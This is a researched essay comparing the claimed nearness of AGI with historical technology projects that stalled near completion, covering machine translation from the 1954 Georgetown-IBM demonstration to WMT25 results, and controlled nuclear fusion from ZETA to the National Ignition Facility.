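# Technology projects that stalled at the last stage, and what they suggest about AI's path to general capability

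## What it means for a project to stall at the last stage

AI systems now do much of the cognitive work that people do, and the people who build and study them disagree about whether what remains is small. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he was still saying five to ten years. But he also lists problems that researchers have yet to solve: today's models do not keep learning from new experience, they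 lose track of information over long tasks, and they make basic logical mistakes even though they can do difficult mathematics.

One can read that list as finishing touches or as most of the job. Other technologies have been in a similar position. Well-informed people once thought that machine translation, nuclear fusion, the sequencing of the human genome, the light source for the newest chip-making machines, Berlin's airport and self-driving cars were nearly finished, but in each case the wait lasted years or decades more.

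Test scores alone do not show how far AI is from general capability. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that places an AI system in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so the system has to work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software for running models, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning state between requests. The same model was therefore either 37.3 or 0.1 percentage points short of a perfect score, depending on the software used. Even a perfect score would not show how well the model does the other things people can do.

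General capability, which most people call AGI, is the ability of one AI system to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do, at their level. Many people use a different threshold. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted. Two people can therefore agree about what every existing system can do and still disagree about whether AGI is here.

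### Stalls and their lookalikes

A last-stage stall is a long delay or permanent halt that begins after people who know the work have judged a project nearly complete. That judgement distinguishes a stall from a project that is merely slow, and outsiders' expectations don't count because they vary too widely.

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) gives the example of the print reader. In August 1957, Edwin Reifler predicted that in about two years a device would read a whole printed page at a glance. In 1959, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel reported that the best estimates he knew of put a reliable and versatile print reader five years away. In 1963, Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary, wrote that for the foreseeable future such devices would handle only very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript. Dreyfus remarked that when Bar-Hillel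 gave his estimate, the print reader was thought to be close and flight to the moon was science fiction, but by 1965 the moon project was well under way.

Some other disappointments resemble a stall at the last stage but differ from it. Alchemists distilled quicksilver from what seemed to be dirt, then spent several hundred years failing to turn lead into gold. They had an early success and a long wait, but they were never close, because turning one metal into another requires changing the nucleus, which no chemical process can do. A government that shuts down a working reactor to save money has ended a project near the finish, but the shutdown doesn't show how hard the remaining work was, because nobody tried it. When a tunnel opens four years late because every phase overran, the delay has built up over the whole job rather than appearing when the engineers thought they had nearly finished.

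It is easier to tell afterwards than at the time whether a project stalled at the last stage or was never close to finishing. An alchemist would have said he was close, and he was as well informed as anyone alive. Calling something a last-stage stall therefore requires some knowledge of what work remained, and for an unfinished project that is what people disagree about.

### The nine and the long tail

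A project can look 90% done and be far from over partly because a small gain in a high success rate requires a large cut in failures. A system that succeeds 90% of the time fails 100 times in 1,000 attempts. At 99%, it fails 10 times, which leaves a tenth as many failures to clean up. Engineers call each such tenfold cut in the failure rate a nine, after the digits in 90%, 99% and 99.9%. Going from 50% to 59% is also a gain of nine percentage points, but it only reduces failures from 500 to 410, a cut of less than a fifth.

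The difference grows when a job has many steps that must all go right. Suppose the steps succeed or fail independently and nothing catches errors along the way. A ten-step job then succeeds 35% of the time at 90% reliability per step, and 90% of the time at 99%. A hundred-step job succeeds 37% of the time at 99% per step but only about once in 38,000 runs at 90%, so a system at 90% is useless for the long job even if it looks impressive on any single step.

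The usual explanation for why each extra nine of reliability is hard to get is the long tail, the very many situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. In an invented example, a system fails on 10% of attempts. Nine of those ten percentage points come from 90 situations that each occur once in 1,000 attempts, another 0.9 points from 90 that each occur once in 10,000, a further 0.09 from 90 that each occur once in 100,000, and so on. Fixing the first 90 situations takes the system from 90% to 99%. The next nine requires only 90 more fixes, none of them harder than the earlier ones, but developers have to run ten times as many attempts to encounter each situation. The nine after that requires ten times as many attempts again.

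From outside, the project in this example would seem to have stopped, although nothing is blocking its progress. Andrej Karpathy, who used to direct AI at Tesla, calls this climb in reliability the "march of nines", and programmers have an old joke, the 90-90 rule, that the last 10% of the code takes another 90% of the time. Real tails of rare situations are less regular than the one in my example. They are worse if the rarer situations are also harder, and much better if a single improvement handles thousands of them at once, as one would hope from a system that generalises.

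### The first-step fallacy

Warnings that AI researchers mistake a good start for a near finish are almost as old as the field. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that within ten years computers would win the world chess championship, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs by then. In 1960 he added that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a man can do.

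Writers on AI often quote that second forecast, but it is less clear than it looks. Muehlhauser (2016), writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, went back to the original sources and found that Simon had immediately added that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and services that depend on meeting face to face. Not everyone in the field shared his confidence. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser also reports, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% expected them to take more than 50. Early AI as a whole was therefore not a last-stage stall, because informed people were split on whether it was nearly complete. Individual projects within it, such as the print reader, are better candidates.

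Dreyfus reviewed those projects in 1965, covering game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In most of them he found quick, dramatic success on easy tasks followed by diminishing returns, though pattern recognition lacked even the early success. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos had a chess program that could beat a beginner on a reduced board. In October 1960 a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Simon lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Dreyfus wrote that, nine years after Los Alamos, the only improvement seemed to be that machines now played badly on a full board. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved school geometry theorems, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years, but they were not doing so by 1963.

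Dreyfus was most annoyed by how researchers measured progress. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited the field's first big anthology, had defined it as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could report that he was getting closer to the moon.

Bar-Hillel had come to a related view through machine translation, where the "few" problems left after a promising first year turned out to be the hard ones. In a later talk to computer scientists, he extended the point to computing in general. He said that going from not doing a thing at all to doing it a little is a much smaller step than going from there to doing it well, yet people who get a computer to do something new tend to believe that the rest is an exercise in technical ability. Dreyfus (1992) quotes the talk in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, an updated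 edition of a 1972 book. Bar-Hillel named this error the first-step fallacy, which means taking early success as evidence that the same approach will reach the goal.

### More work, or the wrong road

Dreyfus wrote that Bar-Hillel was "too generous" in treating the fallacy as a matter of underestimating the work. He argued that to call something even an easy first step, one needs a reason to believe that more such steps would eventually reach the goal.

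Dreyfus was criticizing Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT. Minsky conceded that his students' programs had narrow ranges of application, but he called them steps toward ways of handling knowledge. He also estimated that great intelligence would take about a million facts, that one of the best programs held a few hundred, and that all of them would bog down as their files of information grew. If that is right, adding facts makes a program worse at using them, and nobody can get from a few hundred facts to a million just by adding more. That is what Dreyfus meant when he said that such steps might be strides in the opposite direction.

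People who talk about AI stalling often conflate two claims. One is that the remaining work is larger than it looks, and the other is that the current approach may never lead to general capability. Dreyfus drew this contrast in 1965 when he asked whether researchers were like someone accelerating toward the speed of light, for whom each gain in speed takes more energy than the last, or like a man climbing a tree to reach the moon.

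The two claims predict different things. If the remaining work is merely large, effort on the existing method keeps closing the gap, though each gain takes more effort than the last. Forecasts slip but remain useful, and a much bigger computer ought to help. If the method is wrong, it keeps improving at what it already does but doesn't gain the missing ability, however much effort goes into it. Any solution comes from people trying something else, so extending the trend line can't predict when it will arrive. Both claims fit the same early record of a fast start followed by a slowdown, so we can't tell from the slowdown alone which is true.

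Mitchell (2021), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, extended the argument to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. Her list of four mistakes behind overconfident forecasts begins with the first-step fallacy. People had hailed IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its Watson system and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 each as a step toward general AI. She quotes Dreyfus's later description of researchers who imagine they have been inching along a continuum that ends in AI, so that any improvement counts as progress. She also quotes his version of the tree comparison, which he credits to his brother Stuart, an engineer, and in which the climber is a monkey.

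Mitchell's main evidence is brittleness: deep-learning systems make unpredictable errors in situations that differ from their training data. These errors may be just another case of the long tail. But she attributes them to shortcuts, statistical associations that yield the right answer for the wrong reason, and a system that relies on them could need something other than more training. She leaves open which of the two old claims is right, writing that researchers still debated whether more layers and more data would bring real understanding or whether "something more fundamental is missing".

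### What became of chess

In 1965, Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess. His MIT colleague Seymour Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, recounts arranging for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt, which "very roundly trounced" him. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game under Dreyfus's sentence from 1965. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

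This seems a fair defence of the sentence, but it does not rescue the larger thesis, because Dreyfus had also written that the boundary of what digital computers could do was near, and that to remain optimistic "borders on self-delusion". Papert argued that if Greenblatt's program was a significant development, the boundary was not where Dreyfus had put it. If it was insignificant because it fell short of a world champion, then the boundary lay beyond what most people can do, and the optimists had little reason to worry about it. I think the most useful point in Papert's memo for this report is his complaint that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the puny machines of the first decade, and never asked whether one with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better.

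Computer chess still needed a great deal of work, but its approach eventually succeeded. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, largely by searching enormous numbers of positions. Dreyfus had called this procedure "counting out" and thought it hopeless without a human sense of where to look. Mitchell, who is no AI enthusiast, lists chess, Go and translation between hundreds of languages among the things that turned out to be relatively easy for machines. Her examples of harder problems have also become dated. In 2021, she counted conversational companions among the technologies that were proving much harder than expected.

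Other abilities, such as translation and image recognition, advanced through deep neural networks, which learn from examples, after hand-written rules had failed to deliver the same progress. Dreyfus looks better on this point. Muehlhauser judges his 1965 criticisms of the methods of the day largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, but notes that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a digital computer programmed in the style of the 1960s. The distinction matters because Dreyfus had said that significant developments must await an entirely different sort of computer, when researchers actually needed a different way to use digital computers.

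Chess is still an awkward example for the optimists. Some of the first AI researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intellectual behaviour. But the machine that beat the champion could only play chess, which is about what one would expect if the approach could succeed at chess without leading to general intelligence.

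## Machine translation from 1954 to today

Bar-Hillel found the first-step fallacy in machine translation. The field's first step was a demonstration for reporters at IBM's headquarters in New York on 7 January 1954. An operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences in Latin letters onto punched cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English almost at once. One translation read, "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The *New York Times* ran the story on its front page the next morning.

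IBM had built the system with linguists at Georgetown University under Léon Dostert. It had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, counting stems and endings separately. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reconstructs how it worked. Each item had at most two English equivalents and a few numerical codes. A rule compared the codes of adjacent items only, then picked an equivalent or changed the word order. For instance, the stem "ugl-" could become "angle" or "coal", and the program chose by the ending, translating "ugla" as "angle" and "uglya" as "coal".

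Accounts differ on how many sentences the team had prepared. Reports at the time gave the number as more than 60, while Paul Garvin, the linguist who devised the rules, later printed 49. Most were statements about organic chemistry that followed a few patterns, such as "They produce alcohol out of potatoes" and "Starch is produced out of potatoes". None were questions, negatives or compound sentences. About 20 sentences on other subjects were more varied, and the reporters liked those best. But Hutchins concludes that the team had designed dictionary entries and codes specifically for those sentences, so the same approach could not have widened the system's coverage. Georgetown's researchers reached the same conclusion. When they finally got a government grant in 1956, they studied the coding for a few months and abandoned it.

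The forecasts on record were narrower than the promise often attributed to the team, that it would solve translation within three to five years. Plumb (1954) wrote in the *Times* story, *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, that IBM expected to have a machine designed for translation in three to five years, and that the Georgetown scholars believed they could finish the linguistic part by then. Dostert told another newspaper that in five years, perhaps three, the conversion of meaning by computer "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". That was still a bold forecast to base on a vocabulary of 250 words. Other translation researchers were dismissive, and one sympathetic writer called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk" flight, with a vast amount of work still to come.

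In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) estimated that in June 1952 he was the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on machine translation. By the end of 1958, the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time researchers, and spending that year had reached about three million dollars. Many of these researchers felt that a working system was "just around the corner". Bar-Hillel found this understandable, because an expert reader could often make good use of the rough output. One of the Georgetown teams claimed that high-quality automatic translation from Russian was close, and Erwin Reifler in Seattle expected the remaining linguistic problems to be solved before very long. Informed people therefore judged the job nearly complete, though Bar-Hillel disagreed.

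### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel argued against them in an appendix to that survey, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). He defined high quality as the standard of an average qualified translator, mistakes included. His example was a story of four short sentences in which Little John looks for his toy box and is delighted to find it. The third sentence is "The box was in the pen."

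If "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play, a translator working into French has to choose between "stylo" and "parc". Grammar does not help, because both meanings are nouns. The mathematician Warren Weaver had argued, in a 1949 memorandum that started much of the research, that enough words on either side of an ambiguous word would settle its meaning. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true for an intelligent reader, but not necessarily for a computer.

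A reader works out the meaning from size. An object must be smaller than whatever contains it, and a toy box is much bigger than a writing pen but smaller than a playpen, so the box must be in a playpen. Neither the story nor a bilingual dictionary contains this information. A list of words that tend to occur together doesn't supply it either, as Bar-Hillel showed with the sentences "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". Both use the same words, but "pen" means a writing tool in the first and an enclosure in the second.

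Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone should give the machine this knowledge. He called that a demand for a "universal encyclopedia" and thought it hopeless, because people know far more than anyone could write down. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them. A machine would have to do the same, and nobody had seriously proposed how it could.

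Bar-Hillel admitted that such sentences might be rare, and that a whole scientific article might not contain one. But as long as they turn up sometimes, somebody has to check the output. He also explained why the remaining work looked smaller than it was. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings when the options for each word are multiplied together. A program that settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four cuts that number to 81. This removes more than 99% of the possibilities, but a fifth of the words are still unsettled, and they are the ones that the program's methods could not settle. He borrowed the name "80% fallacy" for the belief that the rest would take little extra effort. He expected these leftover cases to be harder than the others and to need something that the existing programs did not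 have.

His practical advice was to let machines produce a rough version and have people finish it. He thought commercial centres working this way stood a serious chance within a few years.

### ALPAC, and a success with the weather

The agencies funding the research eventually asked a committee to review it. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee of the US National Academy of Sciences (ALPAC, 1966) took "machine translation" to mean producing useful text without human translation or editing. It found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text by that definition, and that "none is in immediate prospect".

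Part of the evidence was a 1965 reading test that compared three English versions of Russian documents: raw output from the US Air Force's system, the same output corrected by an editor, and an ordinary human translation. With the raw output, readers of physics texts were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than with the human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing narrowed the gap, but readers were still 11% slower and understood 13% less. In earth sciences, editing hardly improved comprehension, which was 25% lower with the raw text and 23% lower with the edited one.

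The committee also printed samples from several systems. In a list of plants whose seeds had flown in space, one system translated the Russian word *luk* as "onion/bow" and left the reader to choose. The word has both meanings, and choosing between them requires knowing which of the two has seeds, a clear example of the problem Bar-Hillel had described.

His plan for human editors did no better. When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, the edited versions took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation. There was also little need for them. The government's main translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee questioned spending large sums to mechanize a depressed industry of fewer than 5,000 people.

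American government funding fell steeply after the report. Writing in *Science*, Nelson (1967) counted only a few American institutions that still had projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. The cut is imperfect evidence of how hard the remaining work was, because the committee would have had reason to recommend saving money even if the systems had been better. Hutchins also points out that the committee compared later systems unfavourably with the polished output of the 1954 demonstration, as if that had been a real prototype. But lack of money was not the only obstacle. A decade later, Locke (1975) still wrote that computers "cannot predict meaning".

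One rule-based system from this period succeeded at its task. METEO, developed by researchers at the Université de Montréal, began translating Canadian weather forecasts from English into French in 1977 and came to handle about 80,000 words a day. Forecasters use a small vocabulary and a few types of sentence, and in a forecast a "front" is always a boundary between air masses, never the front of a house or a war. The developers could therefore write rules for nearly everything that came up, and human translators took the sentences the program could not analyse.

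ALPAC had said that excellent machine output from simple or selected text was of no practical significance. METEO showed that it could be very practical when a great deal of simple text needed translating every day. But its developers had avoided the long tail of rare words and constructions by limiting the system to weather forecasts, and its rules were no help in translating a newspaper.

### From rules to examples

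Later researchers made progress by having computers learn from translations that people had already made. Around 1990 a group at IBM used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence *f*, their program looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*).

The first factor is the probability that *e* would occur as an English sentence, which the program estimated from English text. The other is the probability that *f* would be the French version of *e*, which it estimated from matched pairs of English and French sentences. Nobody had to program in the fact that "maison" means "house", because the estimates reflected how often the two words appeared in matching sentences.

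This changed the remaining work. Adding a language had meant years of writing grammar rules, but now it mostly required text, and more text improved the results without anyone having to identify the missing rules. Google Translate launched with this method in 2006, relying partly on the huge collections of translated documents that the United Nations and the European Union publish. But statistical systems assembled sentences from short phrases, choosing the usual translation of a word in its immediate context, so they were bad at anything that depended on words further away. They would still have mistranslated "pen" in the Little John example, or got it right by luck.

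Neural networks removed much of that limit from about 2014, after they had helped end a long plateau in speech recognition. A neural translation system turns each word into a list of numbers and adjusts those numbers based on the other words in the sentence, so "pen" gets a different representation next to "ink" than next to "toddler". It then produces the translation word by word, drawing on the whole source sentence at every step. Google started switching to neural translation in 2016. Translations became much more fluent, and word order in particular improved.

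Fluent machine translation made errors harder to notice, a danger Bar-Hillel had described in 1960, when hardly any machine output was fluent. Some groups were ready to accept smooth translations that were right about 95% of the time. He called this a compromise in the wrong direction, because nothing would warn readers which sentences were wrong. The output of his own day at least looked as if it needed checking, as when it gave "onion/bow" for a word with two meanings.

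Large language models completed the move away from rules. Their developers train them to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, most of which is not translation. Text about toys, boxes and playpens contains much indirect information about their sizes, and a model that learns it predicts better. Developers get something like the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel thought nobody could write, without writing it. His example sentence is no longer a fair test, because textbooks have repeated it for decades and the models were presumably trained on it and its answer.

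These models can also process a whole document and follow instructions about style or terminology. A University of Amsterdam entry in a 2026 competition shows how little remains of the older methods. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models write and refine several candidate translations of each passage. They then chose the best by vote, using other language-model calls to compare the candidates in pairs. The team used this procedure for all 23 translation directions.

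### What the human ratings show

The best regular evidence on translation quality comes from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, whose organisers give all participants the same new texts every year. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 systems, the leading ones rated by human experts in 16 language pairs. To make the test hard, the organisers chose the news, speech and social media texts that software predicted would be hardest to translate. For most pairs, professional translators marked every error as minor or major, then scored each passage from 0 to 100. They scored a professional human translation the same way where one was available.

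The human translation was in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. In the other nine, at least one machine ranked above it. These are the average scores for the 13 pairs that had a human translation and used the 100-point scale:

| Translation | Human | Best system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | −9.9 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | −4.3 |
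| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | −3.4 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | −1.5 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | +0.2 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | +2.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | +2.8 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | +3.0 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | +4.2 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | +5.5 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | +6.3 |
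| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | +7.9 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | +12.9 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model rather than a translation program, was the best system in 11 of these 13 pairs. It dates from 2025, so newer models may well do better.

The table does not show that machines have overtaken good translators. Kocmi and colleagues warn that the human translations contained errors and had not been checked the way a published novel or a sworn translation is. The human translation into Russian scored 70.5, which suggests either that it was mediocre or that raters disliked its style. When several raters scored the same passages, the correlation between their scores was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for Chinese, so small differences between systems in Chinese deserve little weight.

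The systems were also inconsistent. For most passages, at least one system produced an almost perfect translation, scoring 90 or more, but even the best system in each language often fell short of that. A user who cannot judge the translations would not know which one to use.

Results vary among languages with fewer speakers. The best system beat the human translation into Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, but clearly lost to the human translation into Icelandic. In Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, every system and the human translator scored below 10. The raters for Maasai also agreed with each other the least, with a correlation of 0.17, so the low scores may reflect the rating as much as the translations.

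Speech was the hardest kind of text, probably because systems had to translate automatic transcripts that contained errors. In Estonian, the best score was 71.0 for speech and 96.8 for literature. But the English "literature" was two chapters of a story from a fan-fiction site, and nobody had selected it for difficulty. Counting errors may also give high scores to translations that are correct but lifeless. Specialised tests also found weaknesses in handling unconventional spelling and usage, complex sentences, technical terms and grammatical gender.

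Most developers rely on automatic scoring between these yearly tests, but the scores can be badly wrong. Automatic metrics ranked a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT first for translation into Egyptian Arabic, while human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100. Its developers had used similar metrics as a training signal, so the system had partly learned to score well on them.

The organisers made the task harder again for 2026, adding small languages such as Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, along with instructions on how to translate each text (Kocmi, *WMT26 General MT shared task*, 2026). *North Small Translate* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, describes an earlier standard test as mostly "solved" by the best systems and the 2026 test as significantly harder. The reference translations have also changed, and those for WMT's quality-evaluation task are now machine output that people have corrected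 or software has selected (WMT, 2026). In a separate 2026 competition on English–Turkish scientific texts, models were still well behind human experts at following expert terminology (FAU, *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task*, 2026).

### How Bar-Hillel's argument has held up

Bar-Hillel was right about the method of his day. More rules and bigger dictionaries did not make the systems of the 1950s good translators of general text, largely because they lacked the knowledge of the world that he had said translation required. He was also right to worry about smooth output, and that worry is more justified now than when he wrote.

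His stronger claim was wrong. He wrote that no "existing or imaginable program" could determine the meaning of "pen", and that high-quality automatic translation was out of reach "not only in the near future but altogether". His standard for high quality was the average work of a qualified translator, and machines have now reached it for several language pairs and many kinds of text.

In Bar-Hillel's defense, he wrote elsewhere in his survey, when discussing the group at MIT, that he did not believe machines would consistently produce high-quality translations unless their programs enabled them to learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word". This is close to what happened. Bar-Hillel (1962) likewise reported a view that the field would remain at an impasse without a radical change of approach. But in the same article he wrote that he and a growing minority were "quite certain" that fully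 automatic translation would never approach the quality of qualified translators. He had also told the field to stop overrating statistics, and the change of approach later began with statistical methods.

Bar-Hillel wrongly assumed that somebody would have to enter the knowledge as a list of facts, together with a scheme for drawing inferences from them. He judged correctly that nobody could complete such a list, but he did not foresee that a program might extract what it needed from text that people had written for other purposes. This would have been hard to foresee in 1960, and nobody could have tried it then. The magnetic drums that stored the dictionary in the 1954 demonstration could hold about 37 kilobytes, and there was very little text in a form that computers could read. Bar-Hillel identified the obstacle decades before anyone could remove it, but he could not tell from his argument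 whether that would take ten years, sixty or forever.

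## Controlled nuclear fusion

Since 1955, fusion researchers have been able to measure how far they are from their goal, which neither Bar-Hillel nor his opponents could do for machine translation. That year John Lawson, an engineer at the British nuclear laboratory at Harwell, worked out how hot, dense and well insulated the fuel has to be for a reactor to be useful. Researchers have plotted their machines' performance against his conditions ever since. Performance improved steeply for more than 25 years, then stopped improving for tokamaks, the type of machine that had done best.

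### What a reactor has to do

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Most reactor designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which combine into a neutron and a helium nucleus, also called an alpha particle. Nuclei repel each other, so they have to collide very fast to fuse, which in practice means heating the fuel to more than 100 million °C. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from their atoms.

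A reactor has to keep the plasma hot and dense long enough for the reactions to release at least as much energy as the heating used. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a low-density plasma inside a doughnut-shaped chamber for seconds or longer. Laser fusion crushes a small capsule of fuel so hard that part of the fuel burns before it flies apart.

Let *n* be the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, *T* the temperature in units of energy, and τ the confinement time, a measure of how slowly heat leaks out. The plasma contains 3*nT* of heat per cubic metre and loses it at a rate of 3*nT*/τ. In an equal mix of deuterium and tritium, the alpha particles put heat back at a rate of *n*²⟨σv⟩*E*/4, where ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei react at that temperature and *E* is the energy of one alpha particle. Leaving radiation losses aside, the plasma stays hot without outside help once

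*n*τ ≥ 12*T* / (⟨σv⟩*E*).

Researchers often multiply both sides of the Lawson criterion for ignition by temperature, *T*, to get a single figure, the triple product *nT*τ, where *n* is density and τ is energy confinement time. Ignition requires a triple product of about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³ at 15 keV, close to the temperature where the requirement is lowest. One keV, or thousand electronvolts, corresponds to about 11.6 million °C.

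A fusion plasma can make up for low density with a longer confinement time, and vice versa. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, is expected to hold 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre with a confinement time of 3.7 seconds. In a laser shot in August 2021, the density was about 150 billion times higher and the burn lasted 89 trillionths of a second. Wurzel and Hsu, who keep the standard compilation of results from fusion machines, give these figures in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025). They warn that temperature cannot be traded in the same way, so a high triple product may mean little if the temperature is wrong.

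The other common measure is the gain, *Q*, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy used to heat the fuel. In a steady plasma the alpha particles carry a fifth of the fusion power, so they supply a share *Q*/(*Q* + 5) of all the heating. By the formula above, that is also the share of the ignition triple product that the plasma has reached. A gain of 1, known as scientific breakeven, therefore takes one sixth of the triple product needed for ignition, and a gain of 10 takes two thirds, so a fourfold improvement in the triple product raises the gain from 1 to 10. Equal increases in the triple product raise the gain by more as the plasma nears ignition, which is the reverse of the arithmetic of the nines.

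### From ZETA to JET

The first announcement of controlled fusion, in January 1958, was a mistake. Harwell reported that ZETA, a machine that squeezed plasma with a strong electric current, was producing neutrons at temperatures of millions of degrees. John Cockcroft, the laboratory's director, told reporters he was 90% certain that the neutrons came from fusion in a uniformly hot plasma. Harwell withdrew the claim in May. The neutrons were real, but they came from a small number of nuclei that instabilities in the plasma had driven into others at high speed. Most of the fuel was much cooler. Wurzel and Hsu put its temperature at about a million degrees and its triple product at 9 × 10¹⁴, more than three million times too low for ignition.

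Physicists were therefore suspicious in 1968, when Lev Artsimovich's group in Moscow reported about 10 million °C in the electrons of a tokamak called T-3. The following year, a British team took a laser to Moscow and confirmed the temperature from the way the plasma scattered the laser's light. Princeton's Model C was a stellarator, a machine whose outside coils supply the whole magnetic field, and its triple product in 1969 was about 200 times lower than T-3's. Princeton rebuilt Model C as a tokamak, which by 1971 had a triple product 680 times that of the original machine. In this case, replacing a poor approach brought a larger gain than tuning it had.

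Progress over the next quarter century was very rapid, as these values from Wurzel and Hsu's compilation show. The values for ITER and for SPARC, a private American tokamak, are projections.

| Machine | Year | Triple product (keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| ZETA | 1957 | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| T-3 | 1969 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| PLT | 1976 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Alcator C | 1984 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| JET | 1991 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
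| TFTR | 1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| SPARC | 2027 (projected) | 6.2 × 10²¹ |
| ITER | 2039 (projected) | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

The triple product rose about 40,000-fold in the 26 years between T-3 and the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton, doubling roughly every 20 months. ITER's target is only nine times TFTR's record, so someone extending the trend in 1995 would have expected a tokamak to reach that target around the end of 2000. Thirty years after TFTR set its record, Wurzel and Hsu still list no tokamak that has beaten it.

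TFTR's designers had hoped for breakeven, but its best gain was 0.28. Its record triple product came from a plasma at 43 keV, well above the ideal temperature, and the gain in that shot was only 0.16. The Joint European Torus (JET) in England did better in October 1997, when roughly 26 megawatts (MW) of heating produced about 16 MW of fusion power, a gain of 0.63. No tokamak has exceeded that gain since. JET later set records for total energy in a single shot, with 59 megajoules (MJ) in 2021 and 69 MJ in 2023, by running longer at gains of 0.33 and 0.37. Its researchers designed those campaigns to prepare for ITER, not to raise the gain, so the lack of improvement since 1997 partly reflects their goals.

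Magnetic fusion only partly fits the definition of a last-stage stall. By the 1980s, many informed people thought breakeven was close, and they were wrong about tokamaks. Few thought a power plant was close. In 1980, when official optimism was at its height, the US Congress passed a law setting a goal of a demonstration plant by the end of the century, still 20 years away.

### The National Ignition Facility

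Laser fusion is a clearer example. At the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, 192 laser beams enter a small metal can and heat its inner walls, which give off X-rays. The X-rays burn away the outside of a fuel capsule a few millimetres wide, and the recoil crushes the deuterium and tritium inside. The US government built NIF mainly for nuclear weapons research. In a two-year campaign that ended on 30 September 2012, scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tried to get more energy out of the fuel than the laser put in.

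The National Ignition Facility (NIF) had failed to achieve ignition by 2012, although its laser had exceeded its design energy of 1.8 MJ and its capsules were better than expected, according to Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* (2012). Researchers had improved results by a factor of about 100 and needed another factor of ten. Christopher Deeney, an official at the agency that funds NIF, said that the schedule had relied on computer simulations, and that he would have been announcing success if they had been accurate. Experts who reviewed the campaign found too many uncertainties to predict whether the approach would ever work, according to Nuclear News (2013). By May 2016, the agency itself was questioning whether NIF could reach ignition in its current form, rather than when, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported.

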